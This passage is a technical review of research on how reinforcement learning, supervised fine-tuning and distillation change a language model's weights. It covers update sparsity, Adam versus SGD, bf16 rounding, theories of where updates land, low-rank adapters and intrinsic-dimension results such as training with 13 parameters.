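The difference in update size also confounds a test of low rank. Yu and colleagues kept only the largest 1% of the SVD components of each update and rescaled them to the original norm, much as Cai and colleagues had done with a single component. The distilled model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 39.4% to 41.5%, compared with 29.2% for the starting model, while the SFT model's score fell from 38.3% to 1.7%. The SFT update was 17 times as large, so the rescaling was again bound to disturb that model more.

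On this evidence, step size explains the contrast between SFT and RL at least as well as the data does. It also fits two earlier findings. The SFT checkpoints in the original comparison were trained at much higher learning rates than the RL ones, and most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL. However, the ORPO model stayed sparse at a high learning rate, so the rate is not the only factor.

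The two explanations may be connected. A model must change more to learn from answers it would rarely write, so developers may choose higher learning rates for SFT. A better test would run SFT on a teacher's answers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for about 530 steps, then compare the update and test scores with those of on-policy distillation. If SFT changed as few weights and scored as well, the source of the answers would matter little.

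Longer training changes more weights, but at a declining rate. In on-policy distillation from JustRL on a different dataset, the share of unchanged weights fell from 76% to 70% between steps 30 and 150 (counting one step per batch of prompts). In SFT, it fell from 43% to 29% between steps 400 and 2,800. In the PRIME run with 21 checkpoints, about 7% of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints, but only about 20% had changed by the end.

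Mukherjee and colleagues argue that training length affects the number of changed weights mainly early in training, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had more than 20 times as many steps as PRIME and 86% of its weights were still unchanged. That comparison is weak evidence, since R1-Zero is almost a hundred times as large. But the number of changed weights should grow somewhat more slowly over time whenever steps partly cancel each other.

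### Plain gradient descent instead of Adam

The optimizer has an even larger effect on the number of weights that change. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, with no running averages. Researchers have generally found it poor for training transformers on text. In 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues compared RLVR using SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 with RLVR using AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, at 10⁻⁶.

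| Model and task | Mean score, AdamW / SGD | Unchanged, AdamW / SGD | Effective rank, AdamW / SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, math | 55.6 / 55.8 | 91.30% / 99.99% | 88% / 26% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, math | 46.0 / 48.6 | 91.09% / 99.94% | 88% / 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 41.8 / 50.5 | 92.01% / 99.94% | 88% / 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed puzzles | 57.1 / 56.5 | 86.69% / 99.84% | 87% / 26% |

In these runs, SGD matched AdamW while changing between 0.01% and 0.16% of the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues report up to 0.46% across all their experiments. The result held with both PPO and GRPO, and in the 500-step puzzle run. SGD also saved 15.7 gigabytes of memory on the smaller Qwen model because it does not store Adam's running averages.

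The claim that SGD performs as well as AdamW is reasonable, but the suggestion that it performs better needs more support. Mukherjee and colleagues tried five learning rates for SGD on Qwen3-8B and only one for AdamW. Many of the score differences are small, and each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. They don't report the starting models' scores, which would show how much there was to learn. SGD reached lower rewards at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.1, which suggests that the models trained at 0.1 had learned something.

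The sparsity differs because Adam enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients. Suppose two weights of about 0.02 have steady gradients of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷. Each must move about 0.000061 before its stored bf16 value changes.

| Steady gradient | SGD step at a rate of 0.1 | Steps to change the stored value | Adam step at a rate of 10⁻⁶ | Steps to change the stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 7 | about 10⁻⁶ | about 61 |
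| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | about 6,100 | about 10⁻⁶ | about 61 |

When one weight has a much larger gradient than another, SGD changes the first almost at once and leaves the second unchanged for the whole run. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so both weights move equally fast.

Two variants confirm that this scaling is responsible. RMSProp, which keeps Adam's scaling but drops the running average of gradients, left about 86% of the weights unchanged. SGD with a running average but no scaling left at least 99.94% unchanged, like plain SGD.

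SGD also took smaller steps, despite its much higher nominal learning rate. Adam's effective rate for each weight is its learning rate divided by its measure of recent gradient size, and in a code run most of these effective rates were between 1 and 10. SGD's rate of 0.1 would therefore move most weights 10 to 100 times less for the same gradient. The experiment is good evidence that much of the change Adam makes to the weights is unnecessary for the gain in reward. It does not show that SGD would leave as many weights unchanged at a higher rate, such as 1, which also trained successfully.

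Mukherjee and colleagues expected Adam's scaling to matter less in RL than in SFT because recent gradient sizes varied less from weight to weight in RL. The standard deviation of these sizes was 22 times as high in SFT. However, the standard deviation would also be higher if every gradient were larger by the same factor, and a single learning rate could correct for that. The standard deviation relative to the mean would be a better test.

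Effective rank fell partly because so few entries changed. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, 0.01% of the entries is about 1,700. Each changed entry can add at most one to the rank, so the rank cannot exceed about 41% of the maximum. If the changes were scattered at random, some would share a row, and only about 34% of the rows would contain a change. The measured average effective rank for Qwen3-8B was 26%, although its larger matrices have a higher limit. With AdamW the average was 88%, close to the 90% or so expected from random numbers in matrices of the same shapes.

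The number of changed entries explains less of the low rank in the smaller model. In a 2048 × 2048 matrix, 0.06% is about 2,500 entries, which would fall in about 70% of the rows if scattered at random. The effective rank was only 24%, so either the changes cluster in fewer rows and columns, or a few large changes make up most of the sum of squares. Both are plausible with SGD, which moves the weights with the largest gradients furthest.

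SGD may not work as well when feedback is dense. The June 2026 abstract of *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* reported that SGD did worse than AdamW in on-policy distillation, probably because feedback on every token leaves gradient sizes varying widely from weight to weight. A later version of the paper omits the comparison and lists optimizers as future work.

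## Theories of where updates land: KL limits and the pretrained model's geometry

The learning rate, the optimizer and rounding largely explain how many stored weights change. Two theories try to explain which weights change, and in which directions, from properties of the pretrained model. In the three-gate theory, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in November 2025, RL takes small steps, the structure of the pretrained model steers those steps away from the model's most important directions, and rounding hides the smallest changes. Zhang and colleagues proposed the second theory in September 2026, based on how sensitive the model's output is to each weight.

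### Gate one: a limit on the size of a step

Both theories rely on the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's output probabilities respond to a change in the weights. For a model with n weights it is the n × n matrix

F = E[∇log P(y | x) ∇log P(y | x)ᵀ],

where the model itself writes the answer y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Its diagonal entries are the values Fᵢ that Zhang and colleagues used to choose trainable weights. If a small step changes the weights by Δ, the KL divergence between the new model and the old one is approximately

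KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

A direction has high curvature if a short step along it changes the output a lot.

Suppose that one training step changes the output by a KL divergence of at most K. Let μ be the lowest curvature among the directions the step can take, so that ΔᵀFΔ ≥ μ‖Δ‖². Then ½μ‖Δ‖² cannot exceed K, and the change to any single weight matrix satisfies

‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ),

apart from a correction that vanishes as K shrinks.

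Zhu and colleagues argue that K is small in RL by considering a target model, formed by multiplying the probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. They prove that a small step toward this target moves the model no further, measured by KL divergence, than the target's distance from the model before the step. Many RL recipes have no KL penalty, and removing it made little difference to sparsity in the ablation described earlier. For those recipes, their argument relies on clipping. If the probability of every token stayed within a factor of 1 ± ε of its old value, the KL divergence would be on the order of ε². Clipping only removes the incentive to go further, so it does not guarantee this bound, but in one run without a penalty they saw the divergence from the starting model grow steadily.

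The bound is only useful if μ is well above zero. With K = 0.001, it limits the step's norm to 0.045 if μ is 1, but to 45 if μ is one in a million. Over the whole weight space, μ is exactly zero, because some changes have no effect on the output, including a rotation that Zhu and colleagues use in an experiment. Their proof therefore assumes that μ is positive for the directions the update takes, but they do not measure it. If RL does prefer low-curvature directions, as they propose in their second gate, μ is small and the limit on step size is loose.

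The bound on each step does not limit a whole run, since a thousand steps in the same direction could go a thousand times as far as one step. It also does not distinguish RL from SFT, because any training method takes small steps if the learning rate is low enough.

### Gates two and three: what is proved and what is conjectured

The second gate concerns the SVD of the pretrained matrix W₀. Its singular values, in descending order, are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the directions that go with the largest ones are its principal directions. A theorem of Wedin's from 1972 limits how far an update can rotate the leading k of them:

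sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / γₖ, with γₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁.

Here θ is the largest angle between the old and new sets of k directions, and ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update. Each singular value of W₀ also changes by at most ‖ΔW‖₂.

The gap γₖ matters as much as the size of the update. In a random 4096 × 4096 matrix with entries of about 0.02, the singular values run from near zero to 2.6, so neighbors are about 0.0006 apart on average. A random update 0.1% as large has a largest singular value of about 0.0026, four times the average gap, so the theorem puts no limit on the rotation. Pretrained matrices usually have a few much larger singular values with wide gaps between them, and the theorem does limit rotation for those.

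These theorems are sound, but they apply equally to every update of a given size, whatever its direction. The theory's most interesting claim, that RL steps avoid high-curvature directions, is a conjecture. Zhu and colleagues write that the KL limit "naturally favors" low-curvature directions, and it does allow longer steps there. But a gradient points in the direction where the reward rises fastest, which need not be the direction where the limit allows the longest step.

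Gate three is the rounding to bf16 discussed earlier, and later measurements support this part of the theory. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that only 0.4% to 0.5% of a small Qwen3 model's bf16 weights changed per step. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) reran the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice with 32-bit master weights. After rounding, 47.8% of the weights were unchanged in one run and 47.9% in the other, compared with 47.9% in the released model.

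### Singular values after RL and SFT

If RL avoids the principal directions, it should leave the leading singular values and directions of each matrix nearly unchanged. Zhu and colleagues checked this in a Qwen3-8B model that went through SFT and then RL, in a long RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and in the two versions of UniReason 14B. RL left the singular values almost identical and rotated the leading directions very little, while SFT visibly changed both. They found the same small rotations in six agents trained with RL and in two models trained with DPO and SimPO. The DPO and SimPO models never sampled new answers during training, so the pattern does not depend on the on-policy steps in gate one.

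Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on Qwen3-8B in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*. In a representative layer, SFT rotated the leading directions by more than 10°, on-policy distillation by about 1° and RL by less than 0.5°. The relative shift in the singular values was around 10⁻³ for SFT, 10⁻⁴ for distillation and 10⁻⁵ for RL.

A small update has small effects in any direction, which weakens this test. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Shiromani measured, SFT updates were about 15% of the norm of the starting weights, while RL updates were between 0.06% and 0.15%. Adding random noise of relative size 0.1% to a 4096 × 4096 matrix would shift its singular values by about 0.001/√4096, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is the level Shen and colleagues found for RL. An update of the same size that simply scaled up W₀ would shift them by 10⁻³. RL updates, like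 random noise, are therefore not aligned with the principal directions. The shift would have to be smaller than that from noise of equal size to show that RL avoids those directions.

### Principal weights and small weights

Measuring curvature directly takes a lot of compute for models that write long answers, so Zhu and colleagues use a substitute. They approximate W₀ by its leading SVD components and call the largest entries of this approximation the principal weights. They cite earlier experiments in which disturbing these weights sharply reduced reasoning performance. In nearly every layer, principal weights made up a smaller share of the weights that RL changed than expected by chance, whereas small weights were overrepresented.

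Shen and colleagues ran the same test with the top 30% of weights as principal and the bottom 30% by magnitude as small. The share of changed weights that were principal fell from SFT to distillation to RL, and was below 30% for both distillation and RL. The figures for small weights can be used to check the role of rounding. The simple model from the discussion of rounding assumes that training shifts every weight by a random amount unrelated to its size. The total share of changed weights determines the model's only adjustable number.

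| Training | Weights changed | Changed weights that are among the smallest 30%, measured | Predicted from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.7% | 31.9% | about 32% |
| On-policy distillation | 46.3% | 53.6% | about 54% |
| RL | 27.8% | 73.5% | about 75% |

The agreement is close for such a crude model. Rounding is enough to explain both RL's apparent tendency to change small weights and the difference between RL and SFT on this measure.

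Rounding should also push the overlap between RL's changes and the principal weights below chance, because an entry that is large in the low-rank approximation tends to be large in W₀ itself. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal group, the overlap dropped further, which they count as evidence for their theory. But the principal weights that remain are the larger ones, which rounding is most likely to leave unchanged. A better comparison would measure how often principal and non-principal weights of equal magnitude change.

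### Scrambling a layer

Zhu and colleagues' causal evidence for the second gate is the experiment described earlier, in which matching rotations of the value and output matrices in two attention layers removed the overlap with an ordinary run. Weight size could explain that result. A further problem is that rotation does not change the measures of geometry used in gates one and two, which are the singular values of each matrix, the gaps between them and the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. It does change which individual weights are large or small, and this affects rounding and Adam, which both treat each weight separately.

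The head shuffle, added in one of the two layers, is even less informative. Adam moves each weight according to that weight's own gradients, so a shuffled model trained on the same data learns the same thing with its heads in another order. The overlap falls because the comparison still matches weights by their old positions.

A more informative test would keep the update in 32-bit precision, rotate it back to the original coordinates, and compare it with the update from an ordinary run.

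### Training only chosen weights

Zhu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with RL while freezing different groups of weights, which they chose using only the starting model. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Trainable weights | Share of weights in the linear layers | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
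| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst scores, and the model's output moved away from the starting model more slowly than in the other runs. The theory predicts this ordering, but the two halves differ by only about 1.5 points, and the results don't include repeated seeds.

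Weight size may again be the reason. Principal weights tend to be large, so more of their changes stay below the rounding threshold, and the bf16 model that generates the answers changes less. Zhu and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by training a random half of the weights with the same size distribution as the principal half, or by running the experiment entirely in 32 bits.

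### PiSSA and LoRA

Adapters offer a test that depends less on rounding. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts from the leading r components of W₀. With W₀ ≈ UᵣSᵣVᵣᵀ for those components, it sets

B = UᵣSᵣ^½ and A = Sᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ,

trains A and B, and freezes the rest of W₀. Training therefore begins in the principal directions. PiSSA was developed for SFT, and if RL needs to avoid those directions, it should do badly there.

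Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA at ranks 8, 32 and 64 and at learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, for 200 RL steps on the same 1.5-billion-weight model. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early. Results were similar on a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), which tested more than 12 kinds of adapter, also found PiSSA unstable and gave the same explanation.

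However, MiLoRA was also unstable in the same comparison. It starts from the smallest singular components of W₀, about as far from the principal directions as an adapter can begin. If principal directions caused the collapse, MiLoRA would be expected to be more stable.

Step size is a plausible alternative. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the first step of plain gradient descent on A and B changes their product by

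−η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA).

In PiSSA, BBᵀ is UᵣSᵣUᵣᵀ, so the singular values of W₀ multiply the step. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) compares PiSSA with OLoRA, which starts in the same directions but gives them all unit length. It proves that PiSSA's first step is at least sᵣ times as large as OLoRA's, where sᵣ is the smallest of the r singular values. Under Adam, the factor should be nearer the square root of the singular values, because Adam fixes the size of the steps in A and B. The effective learning rate still rises whenever those values exceed one. PiSSA collapsed mainly at high learning rates, as one would expect if its steps were simply too big.

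### The Fisher account

Zhang and colleagues start from individual weights. Unlike the three-gate theory, their bound on gradients, |gᵢ| ≤ S√Fᵢ, needs no positive μ and no gaps between singular values. They also make precise the idea that Fᵢ is low when a weight shifts the scores of the likely tokens equally. At each token, a weight's contribution to Fᵢ is

Var[∂zₐ/∂θᵢ],

where zₐ is the score (the logit) that the model gives to token a before turning scores into probabilities, and the variance is over tokens drawn from the model's own next-token distribution.

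One of the account's two predictions is that the largest gradients should fall on the weights with the highest Fisher values. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% by chance. In on-policy distillation, this overlap was 36% at the start and 48% after 20 updates.

These overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the gradients from 2,400 sampled answers, and the sampling error in each weight's estimate is roughly proportional to √Fᵢ. High-Fisher weights would therefore appear to have the largest gradients even if every expected gradient were zero.

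The evidence is much better for the other prediction, that training only the high-Fisher weights should be enough. Training the top 0.1% and 5% of weights by Fisher score recovered 85% and 99% of the gain from full training, while random sets of the same sizes recovered only about 4% and 74%. The weights were in 32 bits throughout, so rounding of stored weights cannot explain the difference. However, the Fisher ranking covers the whole model, so it may mostly select certain layers or types of matrix, whereas the random sets were spread evenly. The missing control is random sets with the same number of weights in each matrix as the high-Fisher sets, which would show how much the choice of individual weights matters.

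In both theories, the starting model largely determines where learning is easy. But Zhu and colleagues expect RL to work in low-curvature directions, while Zhang and colleagues find that it works best in the weights with the highest Fisher values, where curvature is highest. Both sets of masking results could hold if principal weights are a poor proxy for high-curvature ones.

### Measuring the curvature of real updates

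Shiromani measured the curvature of released updates directly. For each update Δ, Shiromani calculated ΔᵀFΔ on a fixed set of web, chat, math and code text, then divided it by the average for random changes of the same size. This ratio, called leverage, is 1 if the update affects the output as much as an average random change of that size.

| Stage, in models with 7 to 8 billion weights | Size relative to the starting weights | Leverage |
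|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RL directly from the pretrained model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| RL after DPO | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 |
| DPO | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |

The curvature along RL updates is hundreds of times that along a random direction, while the curvature along SFT updates is only about five times as high. Zhu and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which SFT crosses high-curvature regions and RL goes around them.

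Part of the gap comes from update size, because SFT leverage falls as the update grows. In controlled runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 267 to 35 as the update went from 0.024% to 0.13% of the weights' norm, while GRPO leverage stayed between about 200 and 320 over a similar range. The difference is much smaller at equal size, but RL updates still have higher curvature. However, they may avoid the steepest directions, since one DPO update had a leverage of 22,570.

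The measurements also qualify the Fisher account. Shiromani calculated how strongly the large changes in each matrix coincide with high-Fisher weights. For RL updates the value was only 1.0 to 2.0, where 1 means no tendency to coincide. Most of the updates' leverage comes from how changes to many weights combine, and much of it disappears if the signs of the changes are randomized.

Adam probably explains why the changes are not more concentrated. The typical size of a weight's noisy gradient is roughly proportional to √Fᵢ, and Adam divides by that size, so weights with high and low Fisher values move about equally far. Fisher values should matter much more with plain gradient descent, which fits the tiny share of weights it changed in RL. The Fisher account explains well which weights are useful to train, but it explains less well which stored weights end up different.

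Rounding can also produce the pattern that the Fisher account predicts. When Shiromani ran SFT at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ without 32-bit master weights, only small weights moved and the coincidence measure rose to between 10 and 14, whereas it stayed below 1.4 with master weights.

### How an update can be off-principal and still dominated by one direction

Cai and colleagues found that the leading singular direction of an RL update, ΔW, can account for most of the improvement in reasoning. Zhu and colleagues say that RL learns off the principal directions, which are the leading singular directions of the pretrained weights, W₀. The two claims are compatible because they refer to different matrices.

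Suppose W₀ is a 4 × 4 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 10, 5, 1 and 0.5. Adding 0.01 in row 1, column 1 is a rank-one update along the leading direction of W₀. Adding 0.01 in row 3, column 4 is also a rank-one update, but it leaves the two leading directions and their singular values unchanged. An update can therefore be both low rank and entirely off-principal.

An off-principal update can still have high rank. If the leading 64 directions of a 4096 × 4096 matrix count as principal, an update could use all 4,032 of the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why rank-one LoRA works in RL, since a small adapter can approximate off-principal changes. This explanation requires the useful part of the change to be low-rank as well, which the three gates do not imply.

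In one RL run, Shen and colleagues found that the changed weights included fewer principal weights than chance would predict. The stable rank of the accumulated update fell as RL training went on, whereas it rose during SFT.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a few directions are enough for on-policy distillation. About a fifth of the way through training, they took the 16 leading input directions of the update so far and removed every other component from later gradients:

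G ← GVVᵀ,

where the columns of V are the 16 directions. Distillation continued essentially unharmed, while the same restriction made SFT worse. PiSSA, too, starts training in a few directions, but takes them from W₀, whereas these came from the update. A tight limit on rank can evidently be harmless if the directions suit the task.

The two findings may describe different parts of the same update. In the DAPO model that Cai and colleagues examined, the leading component held about 4% of the update's sum of squares, so counts of changed weights mostly reflect the rest. Comparing u₁ and v₁, the leading directions of an RL update, with the principal directions of W₀ would show whether the part that improves reasoning is off-principal.

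## Intrinsic dimension: how few parameters are enough

In a model with 8 billion weights, even a rank-one adapter has about three million trainable parameters. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable parameters with which training still works. It is separate from both sparsity and rank, because a fixed random projection can turn a handful of trained parameters into an update that changes every weight and usually has full rank.

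### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proposed a way to measure it. For a network with D weights, they fix the starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and set

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

The optimizer adjusts only z, a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Each number in z moves all the weights along one random direction. Training is repeated with increasing values of d, and the intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. With a threshold of 100%, tiny differences in accuracy changed the measured dimension a lot.

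Their toy example has 1,000 weights. The first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, the weights can move in 990 independent directions while still meeting all ten requirements. A random subspace almost surely contains a solution once it has ten dimensions, much as a random plane in three-dimensional space almost surely crosses a given line. The measured intrinsic dimension was 10, as expected.

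Real networks also needed far fewer numbers than they had weights. A network with 199,210 weights that recognizes handwritten digits needed about 750 numbers. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so extra weights mostly added more ways to solve the same problem. Balancing a simulated pendulum took 4 numbers, and playing Pong from the screen took about 6,000.

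### Fine-tuning with a few hundred numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, merely storing a dense P with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes. They replaced it with a structured projection called the Fastfood transform:

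θ = θ₀ + HGΠHBz.

Here B flips signs at random, H is a fixed matrix of +1s and −1s, Π shuffles the entries, and G multiplies each entry by a random number. Their product behaves much like a random projection, but is fast to compute and doesn't require storing the full matrix.

They also tried a layer-aware version, which trains one extra number λᵢ to scale the update in each layer i:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ.

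The scales count toward the total, so z is shorter by the number of layers. The table gives the number of parameters needed for 90% of full performance on two tasks. In MRPC, the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and there are about 3,700 training examples. QQP is the same task for pairs of questions and has about 363,000 examples.

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer-aware | QQP, plain | QQP, layer-aware |
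|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

Pretraining seems to make such small updates possible. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, although pretraining never used those tasks. The target was 90% of the performance each checkpoint could reach with full fine-tuning. That performance usually improves with more pretraining, so the target probably rose while the intrinsic dimension fell.

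Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. This evidence is weaker because it comes from existing models that differed in pretraining data and method as well as size.

A low intrinsic dimension may help explain why a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn from a few thousand examples without memorizing them. If training can adjust only d numbers, it can choose among relatively few models, and one of those is unlikely to fit m examples well by luck. In the bound that Aghajanyan and colleagues derive, the error rate on new examples exceeds the training error by at most an amount proportional to √(d/m). For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, d is 207 and m is about 3,700, so √(d/m) is about 0.24. If d were all 355 million weights, it would be about 310, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so 0.24 is not a guarantee.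 The bound also covers only models trained in the small subspace, and ordinary fine-tuning is not restricted this way.

The figure of 200 parameters has other limits. In the classification tasks tested, the model only picks one of a few labels, which is much simpler than writing a solution to a problem. The 90% threshold is also lenient. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" scores about 67%. If full fine-tuning scored 90%, the threshold would be 81%, and reaching it would take only about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over always answering "yes".

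The measured intrinsic dimension also depends on the method. A different projection can more than halve it, as the table shows. *The Goldilocks Zone* found that it depends on the initial weights, and *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that it depends on the optimizer and the chosen tolerance. The second paper also found that networks that kept only their largest weights often reached low loss with fewer parameters than random subspaces needed. Random projections are also hard to optimize in large models, so *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses LoRA adapters of different sizes instead. A measured intrinsic dimension is an upper bound, because a better projection or optimizer might need fewer parameters.

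### TinyLoRA

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took the idea to RL on math problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds on an adapter called LoRA-XS, which takes the r largest SVD components of a weight matrix, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, and trains only a small r × r matrix R between them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ.

TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

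W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ are trainable. The main experiments use r = 2, so the update to each matrix has rank at most two.

If every matrix had its own v, Qwen2.5-7B would need at least 196 trainable numbers, one for each of the seven adapted matrices in each of its 28 layers. To go lower, several matrices can share the same v. If all of them share it, the whole model can have a single trainable number. The figure of 13 is consistent with one number per group of up to 16 matrices, since 196/16 is 12.25. For a fixed number of parameters, though, Morris and colleagues got better results from less sharing and a smaller u.

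They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, using GRPO or SFT. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best average over three seeds. With 13 parameters, GRPO reached 91% and SFT 83%. With 120, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%. (The 95% may be a mistake, because elsewhere they describe 95% as the share of the full improvement that 120 parameters recovered.) SFT worked best with at least a million parameters.

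They also trained models on harder math problems and tested them on GSM8K and five other benchmarks. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the share of full training's average gain that each adapter recovered.

| Model | Trainable parameters | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 76.0 | 32.7 | |
| | 16 | 80.9 | 37.1 | 29% |
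| | 252 | 85.4 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | all | 87.0 | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 88.2 | 40.3 | |
| | 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | all | 91.7 | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 65.5 | 37.2 | |
| | 196 | 72.5 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 86.0 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | all | 90.2 | 59.5 | 100% |

Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500 parameters but barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They tested only math and caution that the results may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

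### Where the untrained model started

Morris and colleagues give two GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before their training, 76% in the text and 88.2% in the table. Training 13 parameters therefore added 15 points by the first score and 3.6 by the second. The Weekly Kaitchup's *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, a newsletter commentary published the same week as the paper, uses the smaller gain and asks whether the result is "just Qwen, again".

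The 88.2% appears to belong to a different model. The table's caption credits the untrained and fully trained rows to Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who trained ten base models with RL in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Their paper has both rows, with the same scores on all six benchmarks, but lists them under the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction tuning. They also tested the untrained model by always taking its most probable next token, and the trained one by sampling.

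The 76% may be a mistake too, since it matches the table's score for the untrained 3-billion-weight model. Or it may be a real measurement made with a prompt or answer format that the 7-billion-weight model handled badly. The 3-billion-weight model's baseline is also inconsistent. In one experiment, Morris and colleagues describe a score of 70% as an improvement of more than 10 points, so the untrained model must have scored below 60%, compared with 76.0% in the table. If the baseline depends that much on the test setup, some of the gain may come from learning the answer format the grader accepts.

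The mismatch affects not only GSM8K but also the claim that 196 parameters retain 87% of the improvement on six benchmarks. That figure compares an adapter on the Instruct model with the base model's scores before and after training, which would be fair only if the adapter runs also used the base model and were mislabeled in the table. The rows for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are more reliable because the labels in both papers match. In those rows, 196 parameters recovered only 29% of the gain.

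The 8-point gap between GRPO and SFT at 13 parameters is the same whatever the baseline, but the baseline determines whether SFT improved the model. If the untrained model scored 76%, SFT helped somewhat; if it scored about 88%, SFT made it worse.

The trend with model size is also harder to interpret because larger models start closer to their fully trained performance. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% of that performance, and they suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful. In the results of Zeng and colleagues, the base model with 0.5 billion weights started at 74% of its fully trained score on GSM8K, while the 7-billion-weight model started at 96% and the 32-billion-weight model at 97%. By the 90% rule that Li and colleagues used, the two larger models would have an intrinsic dimension of zero.

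### What 208 bits can carry

Thirteen bf16 numbers take up 13 × 16 = 208 bits, or 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text. There are therefore at most 2²⁰⁸, or about 4 × 10⁶², different models that training can produce. The pretrained weights and the random matrices fix this set of models before training begins, and training selects one of them.

The adapter's 13 numbers take up 208 bits, which sets a hard limit on how much it can store about its training data. That is less than 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 problems in GSM8K, so the adapter cannot have memorized the answers. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so the adapter could hold six at most. Training would probably store far less than that. When Li and colleagues gave 50,000 images random labels, a network needed 190,000 numbers to memorize them at 90% accuracy, or 3.8 numbers per label. At that rate, 13 numbers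 would store about three labels.

A few bits can still change behavior a great deal. If a model can both answer at once and work through a problem step by step, one bit is enough to choose between the two. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. In their runs, adapters with more parameters tended to produce longer answers and earn higher rewards, but the researchers did not test whether length caused the improvement. The small number of bits does not prove the theory either, because although it rules out storing many new facts, a few bits could in principle specify a useful procedure that the model had never followed.

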